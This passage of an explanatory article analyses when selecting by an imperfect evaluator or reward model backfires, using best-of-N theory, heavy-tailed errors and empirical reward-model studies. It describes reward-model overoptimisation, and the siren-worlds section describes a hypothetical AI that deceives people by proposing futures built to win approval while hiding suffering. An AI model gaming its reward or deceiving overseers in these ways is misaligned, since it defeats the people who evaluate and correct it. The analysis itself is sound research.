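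### Features that never vary or always vary together

A sample can cover the full range of every feature and still lack important combinations. Suppose each worked exercise adds 2 points to an explanation's true value and each diagram adds nothing, but every explanation in the sample has as many diagrams as exercises. The grades show only that an exercise and a diagram together add 2 points. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit equally well, and regularised regression will typically assign about 1 to each.

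In the pool, the numbers of diagrams and exercises don't always rise together. An explanation with ten diagrams and no exercises scores 10 but is worth 0, while one with four exercises and no diagrams scores 4 but is worth 8, so sorting by score puts the worthless explanation first. Checking one feature at a time might find nothing unusual, because the sample may also contain explanations with ten diagrams. The sample lacks a combination of features, which is formally still covariate shift.

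Features that are nearly, but not perfectly, correlated in the sample can also make the weights hard to estimate precisely. If the numbers of exercises and diagrams had a correlation of 0.99 in the sample, the variance of each estimated weight would be about 50 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

If a feature never varies in the sample, the grades contain no information about its effect. For example, an editor might remove every explanation with a factual error before the teachers see any. The evaluator then can't learn from the grades how much a mistake lowers them. The pool still contains explanations with errors, and the evaluator may score a fluent but wrong explanation the same as a fluent and correct one.

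### Extremal Goodhart

All three faults can lead to extremal Goodhart, the breakdown of the relation between score and value at the top. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The first is model insufficiency, in which the evaluator is only an approximation that happens to work in the region where people observed it. The length example is a case of this because the x² term is small at first and dominates later. The second is a change in regime, in which the relation itself differs beyond some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Taking more measurements in calmer weather won't reveal this error.

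The distinction affects whether the publisher gets any warning. In the length example, the line scores the shortest and longest graded explanations about 0.11 too high and those in the middle up to 0.05 too low. This pattern suggests that the true relation is curved, which gives anyone who notices it reason to distrust the top of the ranking. After a change in regime, the graded items may show no such pattern. *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart "especially scary" because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

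### Proxies that leave something out

When an evaluator ignores a feature that matters, such as accuracy, the damage depends on whether a higher score means less of that feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the damage can be unlimited under certain assumptions. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world. An artificial agent changes the world to maximise an objective that includes only some of those attributes. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

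If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because the agent could otherwise trade what remains for more of an attribute that counts. This alone needn't make the person worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true value is certain to end up below any chosen level under two conditions:

1. For every level of true value, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
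2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns help satisfy the first condition. For example, it holds if the attributes contribute separately to both value and resource use, each always requires some minimum amount of resources, and the gain in true value per unit of resources falls toward zero, without ever increasing, as an attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true value rose at first and later fell, whichever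 two attributes the system maximised.

The theorem is about optimisation without end, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that near the starting point, pursuing an objective made of the attributes that matter most at that moment raises true value, as long as the agent doesn't waste resources. Pursuing an imperfect objective further doesn't always cause harm either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in small artificial environments with proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That rate depends on the artificial rewards and environments, so it isn't an estimate for real evaluators.

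Selecting from a fixed pool differs from this model because it can only find items that already have more of one attribute and less of another. It can't move resources between attributes. If factual errors are equally common at every level of fluency, the publisher's top hundred explanations will contain about as many errors as a random hundred, and will be more fluent. If the most fluent explanations come from writers who don't check their facts, the top hundred will contain more errors than a random hundred. If accuracy falls by more than a point for each extra point of fluency, explanations with higher scores will be worse.

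## When does searching a larger pool lead to a worse choice?

Whether a larger pool helps depends on how true value changes with score near the top of the ranking. For best-of-N, the calibration curve determines the winner's expected true value exactly for every N.

### From the calibration curve to the winner's value

Let Q(u) be the height of the calibration curve at score quantile u. Suppose the publisher picks the highest-scoring of N random explanations, and no scores tie.

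1. Each explanation's score quantile is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. An explanation at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all rank below it. Each does so with probability u, so the chance is u^(N−1).
3. Any of the N explanations could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1).
4. A winner at quantile u is worth Q(u) on average. Averaging over all possible quantiles gives

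expected true value of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

At N = 1, the weight N·u^(N−1) is 1 everywhere, so the formula gives the pool's average. As N grows, the weight moves toward the top. The share of the weight above quantile v is 1 − v^N, so at N = 64 about 47% of it lies above the 99th percentile.

In the length example from the previous section, the score rises steadily with length, so an explanation's score quantile equals its length and the calibration curve is 4u(1 − u). The integral is 4N/((N + 1)(N + 2)). This is 0.67 for both a random pick and best-of-2, but it falls to 0.53 at N = 4, 0.30 at N = 10 and 0.04 at N = 100.

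### What one more draw changes

Gui and colleagues also derive the gain from going from N draws to N + 1:

gain = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the amount by which the calibration curve rises at u. An extra draw matters only if it beats the current winner. It then jumps over every quantile between the two. It jumps over u if the current winner is below u, which has probability u^N, and the new item is above u, which has probability 1 − u. The product is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so a 65th draw depends mostly on the slope of the curve around the 98.5th percentile.

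If the calibration curve never falls, the gain can't be negative, so a larger pool never makes the expected choice worse. For very large N, only the curve's slope at the very top matters.

Gui and colleagues prove more generally that the graph of the winner's value against N can't have more turns than the calibration curve. If the calibration curve rises to a single peak and then falls, then once an extra draw fails to raise the winner's value, no later draw will raise it. The graph can also have fewer turns than the curve. In the length example, the calibration curve rises over half its range, but the winner's value never rises with N.

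Wahi lists four patterns from earlier work on best-of-N that an imperfect evaluator can produce as N grows: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Averaging over many prompts can produce a more complicated pattern, because quality may peak at a small N for easy prompts and at a large N for hard ones.

### A fault in the top 0.1%

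Suppose true value rises with rank from 0 to 1, following the calibration curve Q(u) = u, except in the top 0.1%, where every item is worthless.

| N | Chance that the winner is in the top 0.1% | Winner's expected value without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
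| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At N = 10, the fault causes a loss of 0.01, which is too small for a modest test to detect. At N = 1,000, the winner is worse than a random pick. The best pool size is 31, well below the size at which the fault affects most choices, because the average winner is already so good by then that more draws would improve it very little.

If a fault affects only the top share δ of the ranking, it can change the expected value of the winner from a pool of N items by at most the full range of true values multiplied by 1 − (1 − δ)^N. Whatever pool size someone has tested, a fault could be too small to show up there but still ruin the choice from a much larger pool. This is why Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve. If a publisher tested best-of-10 and then took the top hundred of a million items, every item on the shortlist could be in the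 faulty region.

### Independent errors

The shape of the error distribution determines whether the calibration curve falls. Suppose half the items in a pool are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. Each score is the true value plus an error that doesn't depend on whether the item is good. An item with a score of 10 is either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 10.

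If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the item is almost certainly good. The density of Laplace errors falls by the same factor with each extra unit. At a scale of 1, an error of 9 is 2.7 times as likely as an error of 10, and an error of 99 is 2.7 times as likely as an error of 100, so higher scores stop adding evidence. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has much heavier tails, so an error of 9 is 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, but an error of 99 is only 1.04 times as likely as an error of 100. An extreme score is then almost no evidence about the item.

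The chance that the best-of-N winner is good changes as follows:

| N | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 73% | 54% |
| No limit | 100% | 73% | 50% |

Gui and colleagues prove that the same three outcomes occur whenever true value has an upper and a lower limit and the errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's expected value keeps rising toward the best value in the pool, though very slowly. With Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the pool's average and the best value. Smaller errors give a higher plateau, and halving their scale in this example raises it from 73% to 88%. With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's expected value returns to the pool's average, so if some moderate N beats a random pick, there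 must be a best pool size.

That size can be small. For the half-good pool, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 for Student's t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the errors mainly lowers the peak true value and barely changes the N at which it occurs. With 30 degrees of freedom, the distribution is nearly normal and the decline starts at a much larger N. In their simulations, true value was still rising at N = 512, the largest pool they tried, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the average.

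The theorem applies even if only a few of the evaluator's errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest are normally distributed. As N grows, those few errors eventually account for nearly all the extreme scores. Making them rarer only increases the N at which the decline begins.

### When bad items have the largest errors

Independence is a strong assumption. An evaluator's errors may vary more on bad items than on good ones, for instance if an editor removed most of the bad items before anyone graded the sample.

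Suppose again that half the items are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and that all errors are normal with mean 0. The standard deviation of the errors is 1 for good items and 2 for bad items.

| Score | Chance that the item is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.5% |

Best-of-2 picks a good item 59% of the time, which is better than picking at random, but best-of-100 picks one only about 11% of the time. To score 5, a good item has to be four standard deviations above the average score for good items, while a bad item has to be only two and a half above the average for bad items.

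Gui and colleagues prove that if a single true value has the largest errors, the winner's true value approaches that value as N grows without limit. Best-of-N therefore ends up worse than a random pick if bad items have the largest errors, and reaches the best value if the best items do. Their simulations used a range of true values and made the errors either grow or shrink as true value rose. When errors grew, the winner's true value was still rising at N = 512 in all six settings. When errors shrank, it clearly began to fall in four of the six, and in the worst case it fell below that of a random pick.

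A percentage error can have the same effect. Suppose each score is the true value multiplied by 1 plus normal noise. If the worst items are further below zero than the best are above it, the worst items have the largest errors, and one of them will get the top score in a large enough pool.

### *Catastrophic Goodhart*

True value needn't have an upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when every item above a threshold score is kept and the threshold rises indefinitely. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value, the average true value of the selected items returns to the pool's average. If the errors have tails thinner than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the selected items get better without limit. Neither result covers Laplace errors, which have exactly exponential tails.

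The heavy-tailed result agrees with that of Gui and colleagues, but it depends on the errors having heavier tails than the true values. If both had equally heavy tails, an extreme score might well come from an extremely valuable item.

Kwa and colleagues mainly discuss training. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will avoid the reward model's worst errors. This protection can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³ for large t, so an answer scores above a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Training that raised this probability to 10⁻⁵ would add at least 10 to the average score, because 10⁻⁵ × 1,000,000 = 10. The divergence would be only about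 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. About 99.999% of the answers would stay the same, so true value would hardly change.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case true value could also improve.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed in most cases, but one reward model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for text that this reward model would score very highly found little to exploit. A model that produced the best such text 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The search covered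 a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out rare extreme scores.

Light-tailed, independent errors can't explain why true value eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in reward models depend on true value, although they say OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the models they tested.

In their example of such dependence, true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Items with values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other items are scored without error. The errors average zero at every true value and have no heavy tails. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to the first group, because a large error is much more common than an equally large true value. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the selected items' average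 value as 0. It should be 1, because among the items with errors, those worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Their conclusion still holds, because the selected items stop improving, whereas they would improve without limit if the errors were normal and independent of true value.

### Evaluators that only pass or fail items

An evaluator that gives only two scores, pass and fail, has a calibration curve with a single step. All passing items tie for first place, so the curve is flat at the top and the choice among them is random. If passing items are better on average than failing ones, a larger N never makes the choice worse on average, but it adds almost nothing once the pool is nearly certain to contain a passing item.

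Suppose 10% of items are good, and the evaluator passes 2% of the bad ones and misses 30% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 items, 70 good ones and 18 bad ones pass, so a passing item has a 79.5% chance (70/88) of being good. Searching a larger pool cannot raise the winner's chance of being good above this.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that false positives and misses have very different effects. False positives limit the accuracy of best-of-N, while misses only slow it down, and "increasing N fully compensates for false negatives". The exact formula from the same work allows a test of this claim. With p, α and β as in the first section, let q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α be the share of items that pass. The chance that the winner is good is

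[1 − (1 − q)^N] · p(1 − β)/q + (1 − q)^N · pβ/(1 − q).

The first term covers draws in which at least one item passes, and the second covers draws in which every item fails and the choice is random.

| N | 30% of good items missed | No good items missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 49% | 61% |
| 50 | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| No limit | 79.5% | 84.7% |

With 2% false positives, misses lower accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and a larger N doesn't remove that loss. The claim that a larger N makes up for misses holds only in the case for which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* derives it, where the evaluator passes no bad items. In that case, an evaluator with 30% misses needs 41 draws to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 29 for one with no misses, and both approach 100% as N grows.

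Misses matter in the general case because they remove good items from the passing group and leave the bad ones in it. The ceiling depends on α/(1 − β), so missing 30% of good items lowers it as much as raising the false positive rate from 2% to about 2.9%. The advice to concentrate on false positives still holds in this example, because halving them raises the ceiling to 88.6%, more than eliminating every miss would.

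### Siren worlds

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Stuart Armstrong, 2014) describes a well-known thought experiment with an extremely large pool. The items are possible futures for the world, and the evaluator is a person, along with whatever tests and summaries they use to inspect those futures.

Armstrong first imagines a malicious artificial intelligence that can act only by proposing futures for people to approve. It designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible but contains enormous suffering, hidden in details that nobody will inspect. If such a world is possible, an unlimited search through all possible worlds will find it even without a designer. The search will also find "marketing worlds", which contain no deliberate trap but are exceptionally good at winning approval. He argues that really good worlds are unlikely to rank highest, because a world can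 look better when all its resources go into its appearance.

Armstrong thinks a smaller search is safer because these deceptive worlds are much rarer than acceptable ones. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive. A random sample of 10¹¹⁰ worlds would contain about ten billion acceptable ones and have only a one in ten billion chance of including a deceptive one. The same reasoning applies to the fault in the top 0.1%, but the fault here is far smaller.

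One commenter objects that the argument doesn't show that the highest-ranked world is bad. The world with the highest score on an imperfect measure usually won't be the one with the highest true value, but its true value needn't be low. If the score is the best available estimate, the highest-scoring world may still be the best choice, and choosing at random from those above a lower threshold would be worse on average. The commenter is right if the calibration curve keeps rising to the top of the ranking, and Armstrong is right if it falls there.

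Armstrong argues that it would fall because of trade-offs. For example, a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples. Limited resources create a similar trade-off in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Another commenter replies that the trade-off isn't guaranteed, because getting more of one good thing often brings related good things.

The argument therefore assumes that errors depend on true value and that the largest errors belong to bad worlds. Independent normal errors wouldn't produce siren worlds at the top, however large the search. Independent heavy-tailed errors wouldn't favour deceptive worlds over other bad ones, but they would make the choice no better than a random world, which could be disastrous here because almost no random world is acceptable.

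Another objection is that the post just describes overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its data. Armstrong replies that the problem is a wrong target, because the search optimises for approval rather than goodness.

Other commenters doubt that anyone could search through possible universes. Paul Christiano, whose "indirect normativity" proposal inspired the post, adds that the proposal used exhaustive search only to find descriptions of physics and human brains, never to look for good worlds. Armstrong replies to the doubts about feasibility that an artificial intelligence might simulate the results of its own plans and ask people to approve them. That would bring back the original danger without an enormous search, because the designer would choose what people see.

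The safety of a small pool therefore depends on where its items come from. Armstrong's example is a set of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million possible futures. He considers this too few to include a deceptive world by chance, but only if none of the decisions gives power to a system that optimises for approval. A publisher's pool has the same weakness if some writers have learned what the evaluator rewards. Even a small pool could then contain many high-scoring failures.

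## How often do language-model reward models fail at the top?

In theory, a larger pool can keep helping, help only up to a point, or hurt from the second draw onward. Researchers have seen all three with real reward models. Early experiments with very large pools found improvement followed by decline. A broad comparison from 2026 used smaller pools and found failures at the top in only a few cases, all in programming.

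### A maths verifier and its 400th solution

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, an early case from OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an evaluator, which they called a verifier, to judge solutions to school maths problems. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. The researchers labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer, even if its reasoning was faulty, and the verifier learned to estimate the chance that a new solution was correct.

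With a verifier of the same size ranking 100 solutions to each new problem, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. When Cobbe and colleagues tried ranking up to 3,200 solutions, accuracy rose until about 400 and then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

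At N = 400, the value of drawing one more solution depends mostly on the slope of the calibration curve around the 99.75th percentile. The fault was therefore probably confined to roughly the top 0.25% of solutions. The researchers' standard test, which used 100 solutions per problem, would not have revealed it.

Taking a vote among the final answers of several top-ranked solutions worked better than using only the top-ranked solution's answer. With 100 solutions, it was best to include the top three to five in the vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30. This probably works because wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly often reach different answers.

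The same rise and fall has appeared in informal tests with small open models on harder maths problems. A classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions picked better solutions as the pool grew, but often picked worse ones once the pool passed a certain size.

### The gold-model experiments

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, stood in for human judges. The smaller reward models trained on its choices had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

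The answers in the training pairs came from the language model itself, so the labelled sample was close to a fair one. True value still rose and then fell as N grew. For best-of-N, the average gain in true value over a random answer followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α makes true value rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it level off and fall sooner. The researchers chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on pools of up to 60,000 and found them accurate.

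The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since d grows very slowly with N, the decline is slow too. If the peak comes at N = 64, the formula gives:

| N | Gain, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|
| 4 | 69% |
| 16 | 94% |
| 64 | 100% |
| 256 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 60,000 | 40% |
| 890,000 | 0% |

The last row is far outside the tested range. But the rows around the peak help in interpreting other experiments, because someone who stopped at N = 256 would have to detect a loss of only 4% of the gain.

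Larger reward models led to better answers. So did more training comparisons, which also narrowed the gap between proxy score and true value. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially. (The publisher's 2,000 grades would be near this threshold, although a grade carries more information than a comparison and the threshold may be peculiar to this set-up.)

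Gao and colleagues also tried using a larger language model to write the answers. Its answers were better to begin with and improved less through selection, but true value peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy score and true value was almost unchanged. In this experiment, better candidates did not make the reward model's errors more or less harmful.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

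Reward models often have to score text unlike their training data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how this affected one reward model that compared summaries of English texts. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

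| Prompts | Answers | Correctly ordered pairs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

A guess would be right half the time, so translating the answers removed about 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Translating only the prompts removed about 9%. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy, grew only when the answers were unfamiliar.

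LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. Small changes to the answers reduced accuracy faster than confidence, which made the reward model overconfident. Very heavy changes lowered confidence too, and calibration became better than on normal text. A simple warning score based on the reward model's outputs detected translated answers only moderately well. When a translated answer was compared with an untranslated one, the translated answer had the more unusual score 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

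These tests involve a single older reward model and pairs of answers, so they don't measure what happens at the top of a large pool. Gui and colleagues did measure that, using a different kind of unfamiliar input. They had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems, and gave reward models the same answers with the question intact, missing, masked or shuffled. Two of the reward models, from the Tulu and Skywork families, went through all four versions:

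| Reward model and input | Rank accuracy | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Tulu, answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tulu, masked question | 70% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tulu, shuffled question | 61% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
| Skywork, question and answer | 81% | 256 | none |
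| Skywork, answer only | 80% | 256 | none |
| Skywork, masked question | 79% | 256 | none |
| Skywork, shuffled question | 64% | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

Only one of these losses is statistically clear. When Tulu scored answers without the questions, the accuracy of its choices peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The top 1% of its ranking contained a smaller proportion of correct answers than the whole pool.

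Removing the question also changed the format around the answer, which Gui and colleagues name as a possible cause of the decline. Masking the question while keeping the normal chat format caused no clear decline. Skywork ranked the answers almost as well without the question as with it, so much of the evidence that a solution is wrong must be visible in the solution itself.

The experiment also tested two other reward models and used a set of easier school maths problems. None of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a clear decline when the reward model received the question and answer in the normal way.

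### Sixty-five combinations of task and reward model

For a wider test, Gui and colleagues reused public data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). For each prompt, the data contain 32 answers from one of four language models. The prompts cover general knowledge, maths, science, programming and following instructions, and a program can check whether each answer is correct. With 13 reward models and five tasks, the test covers 65 combinations.

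In 59 of the 65 rankings, the top eighth had at least as high a proportion of correct answers as the whole pool. The six failures were all in programming, where nearly half of the 13 reward models failed.

Four of the six gave clear results. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B was highest at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 points by N = 32. With the other three, accuracy was highest at N = 1, so any selection made the choice worse. By N = 32, it had fallen by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B is by far the largest of these models, so size alone doesn't prevent the failure.

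However, two of these three reward models were poor at judging programs in general, not only at the top of the ranking. Frick and colleagues had tested both on pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect. InternLM2-7B gave the correct program the higher score 44% of the time and Nemotron-340B did so 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A simple test on random pairs would have revealed the problem in both models. Frick and colleagues had also noticed that many reward models got worse with more candidates on the same programming benchmark.

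Length may be part of the explanation. The same test included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, gives longer answers higher scores. It chose the correct program only 31% of the time, so correct programs apparently tended to be shorter. A reward model that had learned to reward length in ordinary conversation would then favour incorrect programs. Gui and colleagues looked at features of the high-scoring incorrect programs but say their results don't establish that any such shortcut caused the failures.

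### Does benchmark accuracy predict selection quality?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, or how often it gives the best of two or more answers the highest score. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of selection. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold model, with the others as evaluators, and measured how much of the gold model's own improvement an evaluator could achieve.

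The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems to understate the best-of-N correlation. Their stronger point is that reward models with nearly the same accuracy sometimes gave very different results.

Ordinary noise can't explain that. Suppose true values and errors are normal and independent, as in the worked example with 10,000 items, and let ρ be the correlation between score and true value. The chance that the evaluator orders a random pair correctly is then A = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. The winner's expected gain is ρ times the gain from a perfect evaluator, so an evaluator with accuracy A captures

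sin(π(A − ½))

of the possible gain at every N. This is 59% for an accuracy of 70%, and 81% for an accuracy of 80%. True value never falls.

In one part of the experiment, most of the evaluators' accuracies were between 70% and 80%. True value hardly ever fell as N grew when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but it fell for nearly every evaluator when the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels reversed. Similar accuracies therefore occurred both when true value fell and when it didn't.

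The choice of test prompts also matters. Accuracy on programming prompts correlated at 0.72 with best-of-N results in programming, but only at 0.24 with results in maths. Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for ordinary accuracy from 0.64 to about 0.66. Calibration error predicted best-of-N results poorly, with a correlation of 0.17, as expected if selection depends only on the order of the scores.

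More surprisingly, the most informative test pairs for best-of-N contrasted an answer of average quality with a poor one. If errors among the best answers caused most of the loss, pairs of excellent answers should have been the most informative. Perhaps rejecting poor answers matters more at moderate pool sizes, because selecting a poor answer does much more harm than confusing two good ones.

Findings from later benchmarks differ on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its performance in use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, using new prompts from real users, and reports a strong correlation with best-of-N results. The benchmark is a useful but insufficient guide for reinforcement learning, because a high-scoring reward model can work badly if it comes from a different model family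 than the language model being trained. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave better best-of-N results in maths and programming.

On the other side, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers by individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-N results, compared with 0.09 for two comparable benchmarks. These low correlations are weak evidence. All the paper's reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if it compared only six reward models. With six, a correlation of 0.26 could easily arise by chance whether the true relationship was nonexistent or fairly strong.

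The mixed results make sense if accuracy separates good reward models from bad ones better than it separates good ones from each other. Wen and colleagues compared models whose training labels had been deliberately corrupted to different degrees, which should favour accuracy as a predictor. Choosing among several leading models is harder for a developer. Frick and colleagues found that, among the best reward models of 2024, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after reinforcement learning.

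### Errors that do no harm

Benchmark accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, but in best-of-N, a reward model's mistakes matter only if they change which answer comes first. Putting the two worst of 32 answers in the wrong order, for example, doesn't affect the choice.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, using a simplified mathematical model of training. A wrong score below the average score of the language model's current answers generally does no harm, because training won't make that answer more common. The exception is an excellent answer with a score that low. A wrong score for a very improbable answer also makes little difference at first. This guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, because the answer must be exponentially rarer for the guarantee to last longer. It doesn't rule out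 that long training will make a rare trick common.

Some reward-model errors speed up training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and all others are worth −1, and the language model initially produces the mediocre answer much more often than the best one. With accurate scores, the model first learns to favor the mediocre answer and can keep favoring it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves the language model directly toward the best one.

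This benefit does not arise when selecting from a fixed pool. Accurate scores already put the best item first, so an error can help only by cancelling the harm of another error.

Shang and colleagues used their analysis to exclude harmless errors from the accuracy measure. The revised measure doesn't count a wrong ordering as an error if all the worse answers score below the language model's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the revised measure usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did. But it still didn't predict them reliably, since its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

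### Why decline is common in some studies and rare in others

Pool size accounts for part of the difference. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers and Cobbe and colleagues up to 3,200, while Gui and colleagues had 256 in one experiment and 32 in the other. The maths verifier would have shown no decline in either of the smaller pools, because its accuracy was still rising at 256. A decline that starts within the tested range can also be too small to detect. By the gold-model formula, a reward model that peaks at N = 16 would lose only about 3% of its gain by N = 32, or 0.3 percentage points if selection had raised accuracy by 10.

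The strength of the reward models is a less convincing explanation. Many of the recent ones are larger than any evaluator in the gold-model experiments, where larger evaluators did better. But the same formula, which includes an eventual decline, fitted evaluators of every size in those experiments, and the 340-billion-parameter reward model failed at programming. A reward model's suitability for the task seems to matter more than its general strength.

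How often a decline appears probably depends a good deal on the kind of ground truth. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, changing only the gold model turned a rare decline into a common one. Suppose the highest-scoring answers to a maths problem are all correct, but the very highest are padded with repetition. A program that checks the final answer will record no decline, while a gold model that penalises padding will. Checking correctness can therefore miss a loss of quality that users would notice. A gold model also makes errors, so a fall in its score doesn't necessarily mean that people would like the answers less.

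The data behind the 65 combinations also leave out some of the riskiest cases. With a few exceptions, Frick and colleagues removed prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, partly to exclude lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. False positives do the most damage when correct answers are rare, as they are for the publisher, who wants the best hundred explanations out of a million.

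Six failures in 65 is therefore a fair estimate for pools of 32 answers to moderately difficult questions, but it can't be extended to the publisher's shortlist, which is about as selective as best-of-10,000. Of these experiments, only the one by Gao and colleagues was that selective, and it used another reward model as ground truth.

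## What happens when a quality classifier selects web text?

A text filter scores billions of web pages, far more than the few dozen or few thousand answers a reward model scores for one prompt. The developer then trains a language model on the highest-ranked pages. A page's true value is how much it helps that model. Nobody can measure this for a single page, so researchers filter a crawl in several ways, train a model on each result and compare the models.

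### How the filter works

The developer starts with a reference set, a small collection of text they trust. Nait Saada and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content (384 numbers in their experiments).
2. Take equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the crawl, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
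3. Score the crawl with the classifier. A document's proxy score, from 0 to 1, is the estimated chance that it came from the reference set.
4. Keep the highest-scoring share, such as the top 10%.

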